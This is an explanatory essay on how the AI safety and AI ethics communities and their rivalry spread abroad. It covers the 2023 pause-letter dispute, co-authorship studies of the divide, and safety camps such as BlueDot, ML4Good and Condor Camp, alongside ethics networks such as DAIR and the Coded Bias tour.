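# How AI safety and AI ethics communities spread from the United States and Britain to Europe, Africa, India and Latin America

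## What are the two camps, and what would it mean to export them?

AI safety and AI ethics are two overlapping communities of researchers, campaigners and policy advisers who want to limit the harm done by artificial intelligence. People in AI safety mainly worry about accidents, misuse and loss of control as AI systems grow more capable. People in AI ethics mainly worry about injustice, discrimination, labour conditions, surveillance and corporate power in systems that companies and governments already use. Both communities took shape chiefly in the United States and Britain, though some of their best-known founders were born elsewhere. Since the late 2010s, fellowships, student groups, research networks and NGOs with American or British roots have started or funded groups in Europe, Africa, India and Latin America. They brought reading lists and grants, and in some places also a quarrel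 in which people identify with one community and treat the other as a rival. Whether people in Nairobi, Delhi or São Paulo adopted, changed or ignored this division into two camps depends first on what the quarrel is about.

### Two lines of descent

Fear of losing control of machines is as old as the field. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication, and to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) starts the modern story with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both treated superhuman AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

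A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training measure without doing the job. Another was scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that began in Oxford and the United States and looks for the most effective ways to do good, gave the field much of its moral urgency. Many effective altruists hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

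AI ethics has different origins: applied ethics, critical theory, and the sociology and history of science and technology. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, became a model for the field. They found that commercial face-analysis programs made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics both consolidated in the mid-2010s, when organisations began to put AI to practical use, and ethics research gathered around two conferences: AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency).

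Suppose a hiring program keeps rejecting women. A safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified objective, which a better training method might fix. An ethics researcher tends to see an old inequality that the program now reproduces at scale, and asks who chose the objective and who can challenge it. Roytburg and Miller describe the contrast as one between control and justice.

### The letter and the reply

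These communities had disagreed for years, but most outsiders noticed only in late March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter mixed the two agendas more than its reputation suggests. It raised propaganda and lost jobs alongside "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and it asked for watermarks on synthetic media, audits and liability for harm. It cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms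 of large language models that had become a founding text for the critics.

The citation displeased the people cited. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said that the letter served the priorities of the institute's supporters, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said. On 31 March, she and the other listed authors replied jointly in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru founded DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, after an abrupt and contentious dismissal from Google, as Communications of the ACM recounts in *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*.

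Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but objected to its framing. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the systems themselves. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm, and said the letter overlooked harms including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that migrants facing digital border controls, gig workers and artists should have a say, and that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not decide for them.

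The dispute quickly spread to other languages. A Jesuit university in southern Brazil posted a full Portuguese translation of the reply on 3 April, three days after the original, and the Future of Life Institute offers its letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese.

A second provocation came in May 2023, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics already suspected that talk of doom was good publicity for AI companies, and now the companies' own leaders were endorsing it.

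### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The dispute between the two camps centres on the distraction argument, that attention to hypothetical future catastrophe draws money and concern away from present harm. Sarah Myers West made this argument against the pause letter, saying that a focus on long-term risks distracts from the regulation and enforcement that people need today. Her remark is quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*.

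Critics have argued, mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, that talk of existential risk distracts from harms that AI causes now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) therefore rebuilds their argument as a chain of premises. The first premise is that such talk has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. The second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms.

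Swoboda and colleagues answer each step of the argument in turn. ChatGPT explains the investment boom at least as well as existential worry does, and probably explains the surge in that worry too. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco and energy companies did. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Even if all four effects were real, attention to one AI risk need not reduce attention to others, because a person who learns to worry about one may start to worry about other risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent loss of control of AI.

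This defence is competent but not disinterested, because Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute. The California example is also weaker than it looks. The governor could veto the bill only because the legislature had passed it, so lawmakers had already spent a good part of a session on catastrophic risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the dispute, whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some about its present harms and some about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. They did not consistently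 lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. One experiment hinted that people came to expect present harms to be less serious, but the largest experiment showed no such change.

So the distraction argument looks wrong, or at least unsupported, as a claim about what ordinary readers in two rich countries care about. The critics' sharper complaint is about grants, talented graduates and regulators' time, which no survey experiment measures. That complaint depends on whether the supply of these resources is fixed. It may well be close to fixed in a country with a handful of AI policy researchers and one or two foreign funders willing to pay them, so the distraction argument could be stronger there than in California.

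Safety researchers, in turn, say that their critics dismiss the idea of uncontrollable AI with ridicule instead of argument. Some engineers also make what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that demands for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into anything a developer can build.

### How far apart are they?

Two research teams have tried to measure the divide. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. Fewer than one paper in ten was mixed. They scored authors the same way, kept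 the 4,564 with at least two papers, and linked any two who had written together.

Of those links, 83.1 per cent joined people on the same side, compared with about half if pairing were random. Contact between the two sides went mostly through a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, and the top 5 per cent were on 88 per cent.

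The tables in Roytburg and Miller make the gap look narrower than those headline figures do. They class 51 per cent of repeat authors as mixed. The in-group rates for safety authors (73.5 per cent), ethics authors (68.2 per cent) and everyone together (83.1 per cent) are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation contains only two groups, which suggests that mixed authors were either left out or assigned to one side. The dependence on a few brokers is also mostly a feature of scientific co-authorship in general. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the top 1 per cent of authors still carried 52.9 per cent of the paths. Better evidence of a real but modest gap is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, against 21.5 per cent under random labels.

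People who do not write together may still be on good terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at how each side treats the other on the page, and distinguished four forms of engagement:

- Radical confrontation: active efforts to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement: no substantive dealings with it.
- Compartmentalised coexistence: shared venues and polite mentions, with separate agendas.
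- Critical bridging: mapping the disagreements openly while working together on problems that both sides recognise.

The study covered 3,555 papers, half from AIES and FAccT and half from safety laboratories and researchers. A language model rated each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it integrated the two fields' concerns. Of all the papers, 95.4 per cent showed disengagement. Of the remaining 163, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48 against 0.34 per cent), which fits the ethics community's view that it is being crowded out.

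The small categories need some caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the ratings by hand and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher figure is not an independent check. They also left out social media and forums, where much of the fighting happens. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) places the debate on Twitter/X, at conferences, in the press and in public wagers between opposing researchers. A student in another country who learned the field from Twitter in 2023 would have seen little besides the feud, which is hardly visible in the field's papers.

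### Was the binary ever accurate?

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the two camps are largely caricatures and that even the vocabulary is misleading. "Near-term" harms such as discrimination will continue for decades, while "long-term" loss of control may do serious damage within ten years. The terms "ethics" and "safety" also overlap, since longtermism is itself an ethical position and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the person it misidentifies.

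People also disagree about whether to release models openly, whether AI companies hold too much power, and whether recent progress is a real leap, and many combine their answers in ways that fit neither stereotype. Accelerationists who want faster development, security professionals, open-source developers, and what Bristow and colleagues call the majority world belong to neither camp. The researchers accept that some differences between the camps are real. They think the deepest is how likely each side considers uncontrollable AI to be, and that much of the argument over urgency and resources follows from that. But they fear that a crude picture of two camps will become true as people sort themselves into the groups they keep reading about.

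There is good evidence that the two camps overlapped even in 2023, the year of their quarrel. That year, more than 250 people signed a statement by the executive committee of FAccT, the ethics conference, urging governments to use existing tools against AI harms. The signatories included Gebru and Buolamwini, as well as David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, who are both known for warning about extinction. That October, the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, in a letter on "present harms and emerging threats", which appears in the institute's *FLI Open Letters*.

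None of this contradicts the network studies, because the division into two camps describes who writes with whom fairly well, even though it describes people's beliefs poorly. A caricature can also spread easily, perhaps more easily than the complicated truth, because it fits in a social media post.

### Four things that can travel separately

In *How Ideas Spread*, a 2004 article on international norms, the political scientist Amitav Acharya used the word localisation for the way local actors rework a foreign idea until it fits their existing beliefs and practices. They reframe the idea, remove the parts that do not fit and combine the rest with ideas or practices they already have.

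Acharya's case was ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Around 1990 outsiders proposed a regional security conference on the European model. ASEAN governments disliked the model but adapted the idea of security through dialogue with potential adversaries to their own habits of informal consultation. In 1994 they launched the ASEAN Regional Forum, which they chaired. Later in the decade they resisted another imported norm, turning down a proposal to loosen their rule against interfering in one another's affairs.

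The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, in *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), called a similar process vernacularisation and paid closer attention to the people who carry it out. Activists and NGO staff translate between international institutions and local communities. They may replicate a foreign programme with superficial local changes or produce a true hybrid. They must make an idea sound local enough to win followers at home while keeping it recognisable to the foreigners who pay for it.

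Both accounts are reasons to consider the parts of "the two camps" in AI separately. At least four parts can each spread without the others: the label, the list of concerns, the institutions and money, and the rivalry.

The label is the part of a camp most easily separated from the rest. Wang describes "AI safety" as a boundary object, a term that different groups share but define differently. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety covered discrimination and bias. In the California bill that the governor vetoed, it meant preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses. The meaning varies this much within one country, so knowing that a group in Lagos or Bogotá calls its work "AI safety" isn't enough to know what it works on.

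For each of the four, some observable signs would distinguish adopting (taking it as it stands) from adapting (keeping it but changing its content) and resisting (rejecting it or its sponsors).

| What travels | Where to look | Adopt | Adapt | Resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Names, mission statements, course titles | Uses "AI safety" or "AI ethics" in its original sense | Keeps the term but defines it by local problems | Declines the term, or keeps an older one such as "digital rights" |
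| Concerns | Topics of research, teaching and campaigns | Follows the imported list | Joins imported topics to local ones | Argues that the list does not fit, and sets another |
| Institutions and money | Funders, parent bodies, who chooses the programme | Runs the sponsor's programme on the sponsor's money | Takes foreign money for a programme set locally | Refuses the sponsor, or builds on other funds |
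| Rivalry | Public attacks, joint projects, shared staff | Attacks or shuns the other camp | Keeps a rivalry but draws the line elsewhere | Works with both camps, or openly refuses to choose |

Real cases will fit more than one of these boxes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither visions of utopia and doom nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do in the global South, which is resistance to both lists of concerns. It also sets up a different opposition, between wealthy countries and the rest, so it counts as adaptation on the last row.

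Some of the signs can mislead. A group may write "AI safety" in a grant application and "digital rights" on its own website, which is the strain Merry described, so what it does with the money matters more than what it calls itself. Silence about the other camp is also weak evidence, because about 95 per cent of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined ignore the other side. A new group that does the same is behaving like most researchers everywhere, and only an explicit refusal or a joint project shows resistance to the rivalry. A concern that a group held before the foreign contact began is not an import, and many digital-rights groups were fighting surveillance and discrimination years before anyone offered them a place in a camp.

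## How do safety fellowships and effective-altruism chapters get started in a new country?

Unlike digital rights, AI safety had no local groups to build on in most poorer countries. The person who starts the field there is typically a student or recent graduate who discovered it online or in a local effective-altruism (EA) group. Newcomers then tend to move from a local group to an online reading course, a residential camp, a mentored project, and finally a fellowship or job, often abroad, though some skip steps. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is by an Indian professional living in Germany who read a careers book from 80,000 Hours, an EA charity, and later found the camp on the charity's job board.

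### From reading group to job

Many local groups still build on a syllabus that came from another local group, EA Cambridge. The group spent 2021 developing an online programme about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most mental work as well as people. Its *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) describes a cohort of about 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world. The course had eight weeks of readings and a final project, and participants met in groups of four to six for 90 minutes a week.

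EA Cambridge put the curriculum online, so a student anywhere could start a group with it. Such groups use its readings, its discussion prompts and many of its English terms, such as "inner alignment" (the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its trainers rewarded) and "instrumental convergence" (the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown).

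The Cambridge reading groups grew into BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2022. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, 400 people took part in its first AI safety course that year, and it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. BlueDot says it has trained 12,000 people in total. By 2026 it had raised $71 million and moved its headquarters to San Francisco. Its entry course, described in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Groups of about eight people discuss the readings on Zoom with a facilitator.

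For someone in a country with no group, a BlueDot course is the easiest way in, since it takes only good English, an internet connection and some free evenings. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, by someone who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, praises the course for treating AGI as a matter of incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity. BlueDot also gives grants to people who want to change careers or start projects, so it may later fund newcomers it has taught.

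A residential camp adds teachers who know the field and some 20 other participants who have given up a week to attend. The next step, a research project, is harder because it needs a mentor and mentors are scarce. BlueDot Impact runs a 30-hour project course with weekly advice from a specialist. Without that kind of help, few participants produce projects. AI Safety Collab is an eight-week discussion course that volunteers run with local groups. In its German branch, 63 people took part in the winter 2023 round and handed in fewer than five projects. The next round had 60 participants and two projects, according to AIS Collab Germany.

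The French nonprofit EffiSciences had the same trouble. It set up four self-study groups of five students each and left them to organise themselves. Some of the remote groups soon stopped meeting, and hardly anyone asked for the help it offered. In their account of the organisation's first year, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet also report that many students they had trained could not find a first internship in AI safety, and that the existing programmes were "clogged".

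This shortage helps explain why the last step so often leads abroad, to a fellowship such as MATS in California. Organisers have begun to run fellowships elsewhere, including the Talos Fellowship for European policy work and a research fellowship in Cape Town. AI Safety South Africa, a local group, led the Cape Town project with the University of Cape Town. Fellows could stay in Africa, but the mentoring model and much of the money came from abroad. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the foundation supplied money and research oversight, two other safety funds contributed, and the format followed one that the research group PIBBSS had developed.

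Newcomers at every step also gain access to LessWrong and the EA Forum, the field's two main discussion sites. Organisers advertise camps there and publish the results, often with frank accounts of what went wrong. Readers can use these accounts to check how well the recruitment works.

### What ML4Good's figures can bear

ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good) is the camp that has spread furthest. EffiSciences started it in 2022 by condensing parts of two foreign programmes, the Cambridge reading course and a longer American coding bootcamp called MLAB, into ten days. Early in the camp, participants program for about seven hours a day and work up to building a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, from scratch. Evenings are for talks and safety readings.

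In its first year, EffiSciences reached 700 students across all its activities. Dana and colleagues count 30 of them (4.3 per cent) who were turning towards careers in AI safety research or in recruiting for it. The rates for single activities vary widely.

| Activity | People reached | What became of them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ML4Good camps | 36 | 16 highly involved | 44% |
| Three university courses | 40 | 5 seeking further training | 13% |
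| Introductory talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact | 4% |
| Two hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved | 2% |

On these figures a camp looks ten times as effective as the programme as a whole. Some of that difference is probably real, since ten days in a country lodge affect people more than an evening lecture. But the outcomes differ from row to row, and "still in contact" is much easier to achieve than "highly involved". Dana and colleagues also use "highly involved" generously, including people who were studying further, writing blog posts or leading discussion groups, as well as those with internships.

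The organisers also give a stricter estimate, which counts only the full-time workers who would not have been there without each activity. By this measure, the two camps added the equivalent of 7.4 people, less than half of the 16. The estimate still relies on the organisers' guess about what their own students would have done without them.

Selection inflates the rate further. Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that a camp typically drew 130 to 150 applications, from which staff interviewed about 40 people and took 20, roughly one applicant in seven. They gave more weight to motivation and future plans than to technical background when interviewing applicants. By 2026 they also wanted applicants who had already taken a first step, such as taking a BlueDot course or joining a university group, according to the call for that summer's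 camps (ML4Good, 2026).

If a camp admits people because they intend to work in AI safety, many of its graduates will do so whether or not the camp changes anyone's mind. A better test would be to follow up the 20 or so applicants whom ML4Good interviews and rejects. If a third of them ended up in the field anyway, the camp's real effect would be far below 44 per cent.

BlueDot estimated that 123 of the people who took its 2022 course were working more or less full time on AI safety by 2024. Eighteen of them already were when the course began. BlueDot thought that only 20 of the other 105 would not have been doing this work without the course, and believed it had helped the remaining 85 get there faster.

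Self-reporting adds a different error, because satisfied and committed people are more likely to fill in a survey. AIS Collab Germany reports that about a quarter of participants planned a career in AI safety, but only 18 of 63 participants answered the winter questionnaire and 8 of 60 answered the summer one. A quarter of those who answered is four or five people in winter and two in summer. If nobody who ignored the survey had such plans, the true shares were about 7 and 3 per cent. The organisers call their results indicative.

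Still, the figures suggest that camps are a cheap way to find people who were already leaning towards the field and help them enter it sooner. The French camps cost about €900 per participant, and by 2025 the average camp of 20 cost about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant. Even if only one person changed career because of a camp, it would cost less than a year of a junior researcher's salary in much of western Europe.

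### How the camp spread

The French camp first spread through alumni and friends. People from the first camp formed a group in Lausanne, which ran a Swiss camp in February 2023 with EffiSciences' help, and another team prepared one in Germany. Dana and colleagues offered teachers, a programme, coding exercises and logistical advice to anyone who wanted to run their own camp. They named Italy and India as likely next places, because both had people interested in AI safety but no good way to find the most promising ones.

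By spring 2025, ML4Good listed camps in Switzerland, Germany, Britain, Brazil, Colombia and Italy, and it planned 12 for that year. *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* (2025) describes the first camp in Asia, held in Singapore that September. For spring 2026, ML4Good announced camps in South Africa, Canada, and western and central Europe, each now eight days long, with a governance track alongside the technical one. In its summer call, it added camps in Britain and France and promised one in East Asia.

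The programme used more English as it grew. EffiSciences had written the slides for its one-day training course in French, but it recommended running camps in English so that foreigners could apply. All the 2026 camps were in English, including those in France.

The money for the ML4Good camps came largely from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that had already supported them in 2024. Its *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* (2025) records a grant of $140,382, which would pay for between four and five camps at the average cost. The European Union's Erasmus+ programme helped to fund at least one camp. That camp appears in *AI Safety Courses*, a list by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) of courses that use its textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*.

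The *Atlas* shows that teaching material sometimes reached a new country through a third one, rather than directly from Britain or America. EffiSciences adapted the Cambridge syllabus into an accredited university course, the Turing Seminar, and began turning its teaching material into a textbook. Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) published the result in English as *AI Safety Atlas*, again with Open Philanthropy's money. The Singapore camp then used it as its main book. By 2025 a newcomer in Asia could therefore study a Cambridge reading list adapted in Paris.

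CeSIA's list shows 33 courses by 12 organisers. The organisers include ML4Good, local groups in Hungary, India, Norway, London, Gothenburg and Vancouver, a group for Latin America and one for Russian speakers. The real number of groups is certainly higher, because the list leaves out those that use other materials. AI Safety South Africa, which ran the Cape Town fellowship, is not on it.

Participants are also spread unevenly. AI Safety Collab had 236 in its spring 2025 round, about four times as many as the German programme it grew out of had the summer before, and they lived in more than 30 countries. Of the 234 whose locations the organisers recorded, 32 were in London, 15 in Paris, 12 in Berlin, 10 in Moscow and 9 in Bengaluru. Abuja and Kigali, the two African cities the organisers mention, had 5 between them. At least a fifth of the participants lived in London, New York or Los Angeles.

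### Boom, crash and a change of name

Money and reputation affected new groups as much as syllabuses did. Renan Araújo worked on Condor Camp, a talent search for Brazilian university students. Drawing on his own work and on conversations with dozens of organisers elsewhere, he described three phases of recruitment in low- and middle-income countries up to mid-2023.

During the growth phase, which lasted until November 2022, funders readily paid for experiments, and people with an EA background but little knowledge of AI safety started projects in new countries. They usually presented AI as one longtermist cause among several, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was awkward in places where poverty and poor health care are more urgent. Araújo found that many organisers disliked talking about future generations to such audiences, and that some preferred to show how an unlikely disaster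 can damage things people already care about, as Covid had just damaged schools, hospitals and economies.

The crisis phase began when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's biggest donors. His money vanished and other funders slowed down, while reports of racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people in the movement damaged its reputation. Araújo thought experimental projects suffered most, and that many of those were in poorer countries. Young organisers there often help support their families and cannot wait months for a grant. Some had moved on by the time funding returned. The interruption could be slight in richer countries. The Lausanne group, for example, ran its first camp in the middle of this phase.

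Araújo also heard reports from Brazil, India and Mexico that professors and other experts were telling students, including Condor Camp participants, that AI safety work resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. He believed this discouraged some people and limited the reach of some projects, but he called the evidence anecdotal and gave no numbers. He does not describe the critics as belonging to a rival camp, and their objections had no obvious connection to the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics.

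The mainstream phase started in March 2023, when the pause letter made it respectable to discuss extreme scenarios. Even Brazil's national news covered AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. Araújo reported that Condor Camp and other projects that had covered several EA causes now concentrated on AI safety, and that the field was gradually separating from EA.

The groups' names support his account. Of the 12 organisers on CeSIA's list, only EA Norway has EA in its name, and the Cambridge chapter's course now belongs to an organisation called BlueDot. Recruiting channels have changed much less. In 2026 ML4Good was still asking the EA community for referrals and holding an alumni meeting at EA Global, the movement's conference, in London. Oliveira told Gaspar that reaching people outside the existing "bubble" was one of the hardest parts of the job, and the German organisers recommended more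 outreach to non-EA networks. Groups may have loosened their ties to EA in their names and in how they introduce the subject, but they kept getting many of their recruits and much of their money from the same sources.

Araújo also worried that governments in developing countries may see AI mainly as something to catch up with. He pointed out that Brazilian presidents of the left and right have treated environmental protection as a luxury for rich nations, and said they could treat AI safety the same way. An organiser might respond by presenting safety as a way to close the gap with the leading countries, but that could also encourage faster development, the opposite of what many in the field want. He advised newcomers to begin by training a few colleagues, and to approach policymakers only after they had built a record and received good feedback from experienced people. He added that organisers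 outside the main EA centres may overestimate the risk of asking for such feedback.

### Who is on the reading lists

Students who learn a field from a syllabus also learn which writers people in the field consider worth reading. The core readings of the 2021 Cambridge course include Bostrom, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and staff of the large AI laboratories, but nobody from AI ethics. In the one week on governance, participants read an essay about Open Philanthropy's own grants for AI governance. When one participant complained that the required readings assumed AGI would have large-scale goals, the curriculum's designer promptly swapped in a text that discussed the question, though the two already accepted most of the same premises.

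BlueDot later included more AI ethics concerns. BlueDot Impact's *What risks does AI pose?*, a core reading on one of its lists, opens with harms that AI already causes, including biased hiring systems, American courtroom algorithms that kept Black defendants in detention for longer, and the low pay and mental strain of outsourced data workers. The treatment is sympathetic but short, with about 240 words on discrimination and worker exploitation combined and more than 700 on ways of losing control of AI. The text presents these harms as items in a list of risks, and a student could finish it without learning that critics such as Gebru blame them on the power of the companies that build AI.

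The critics' own writing is easy to miss. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, the list that includes this text, has seven core resources, one of which is an essay by the chief executive of Anthropic. It then lists 22 optional resources, and the last is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the critics' founding text. The optional resources also include an article on three men whom police wrongly arrested because of AI, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which calls for faster technological progress.

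The newer courses have a narrower emphasis. The readings on harm in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, from March 2026, deal with AI takeover, bioterrorism, coups and cyberattacks. The September 2026 outline of the same course, in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, has separate lessons on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and none on discrimination or labour. It also has a lesson on objections. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, part of its governance course, assigns an optional reading that challenges the field's strategy by questioning whether alignment is the right goal at all, although its writer takes the danger of superintelligent AI seriously.

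BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* includes a question for applicants: "Is this corporate AI governance or AI ethics?" BlueDot answers that the course is about the policies and institutions that shape increasingly capable AI and that it does not teach corporate compliance, but doesn't mention ethics. BlueDot also says the course relies heavily on American examples and covers Britain, the European Union, China and international coordination, so an applicant from Nairobi or São Paulo would have to supply the local cases.

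AIS Collab Germany planned to add readings on German and European governance. The governance chapter of the *Atlas* (Chapter 4, by Martinet, Grey and Cizem) lists accountability and the distribution of power and wealth under "systemic challenges", beside the race between developers. The ethics community would recognise the first two concerns, although the chapter's other main headings, such as proliferation and control over computing power, come from the safety field.

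These materials largely leave out AI ethics without attacking it, as do most of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined. A student who became hostile to AI ethics probably picked that up from social media or from other people. EffiSciences even spoke of ethics with some envy, because French professors could already teach it and win support for their research. Dana and colleagues called the two fields complementary and wanted them to collaborate. They planned to introduce AI safety to researchers, who could then adapt their agendas to it, but they did not propose that safety researchers do the same with ethics.

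## How do critical-AI and digital-rights networks spread?

The AI ethics community includes critical-AI networks, which link researchers and activists who study AI as a matter of power, labour and injustice, and digital-rights groups, which are NGOs that defend privacy, free expression and equality in the use of technology. When an American or European organisation of either kind enters a new country, it usually looks for someone already doing related work there and offers them a grant, a fellowship, a joint publication or a chance to speak publicly. These organisations seldom open chapters abroad, and they have no equivalent of the BlueDot course or the ML4Good camp.

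Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellows* lists Tarcizio Silva, who worked from 2023 to 2025 on AI policy in Brazil and on automated systems that repeat old discrimination against Black people. Before India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, the AI Now Institute published a series of interviews with the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru and The Maybe. Some people's careers connect organisations without any of them opening a branch. Chenai Chair, interviewed in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, founded My Data Rights and has led programmes for Mozilla in Africa.

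### DAIR and its African members

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021 with $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). The money came from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations, all of them American. MacArthur has given a further $2.25 million since 2023.

The "Distributed" in DAIR's name refers to its members, who live across North America, Europe and Africa. Its first research fellow, Raesetje Sefala, uses satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes South African neighbourhoods. Other members were already established in African AI research. Nyalleng Moorosi was a founding member of the Deep Learning Indaba, a pan-African machine-learning gathering, and had been one of the first employees at Google's African research lab. Kathleen Siminyu is a trustee of the Indaba and a director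 of the Masakhane Research Foundation, which works on African languages. Ciira wa Maina, an adviser, lectures in Nyeri, Kenya, and co-founded Data Science Africa. DAIR gave these people a new platform, but several of them had already trained or worked at African institutions.

DAIR's largest African project is a federation of small language-technology companies. Gebru, who grew up in Ethiopia, traces the idea to the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022, when hateful posts spread on platforms that could not moderate Tigrinya properly. DAIR's *Huniki Federation* names Khaya AI, Ghana NLP, Lesan AI, Lelapa and Algorine as participants. Each builds models for particular languages and stays independent, but they can share data and look for clients together. DAIR plans a single interface to all their tools and a small data centre to run them.

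Huniki requires its members to source data ethically. Lesan, which translates Amharic and Tigrinya, pays speakers of different dialects instead of scraping the web. The MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* reports that Lesan's system has outperformed Google's and Microsoft's translators, though the foundation funds DAIR and doesn't say which test was used or when. General models improve quickly, so such a lead may not last. The project also answers the scoping argument against the ethics camp in practice, because a network of critics is helping to start companies.

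### A film in Nairobi

Joy Buolamwini, who wrote *Gender Shades* with Gebru, founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against harmful AI. *Coded Bias*, Shalini Kantayya's documentary about the research, premiered in 2020 and was on Netflix from 2021 until April 2025. Buolamwini then wanted to keep the film in circulation without relying on any one distributor, as she explained in *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI*, a podcast from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, recorded in Nairobi. Buolamwini held a fellowship at Oxford, and the institute supported a world tour.

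The Algorithmic Justice League's *Coded Bias 5th Anniversary World Tour* opened at the Paris AI summit on 10 February 2025. The later stops listed are Taiwan, Rwanda, Oxford in Mississippi and Oxford in England. The League also offers a kit for people who want to organise their own screening, which is roughly its closest equivalent to the safety camp's downloadable syllabus.

The Nairobi screening on 11 October 2025 came about through an elite network. Angela Oduor Lungati, who directs the Kenyan nonprofit Ushahidi, had met Buolamwini in Davos that January through the World Economic Forum's Young Global Leaders programme, to which both belonged. When Lungati heard that Buolamwini was coming to Nairobi, she insisted on hosting. Baraza Media Lab was the other local partner, and a panel discussion followed the film, according to Labanya in *Nairobi to host AI documentary screening as ethics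 debate intensifies*.

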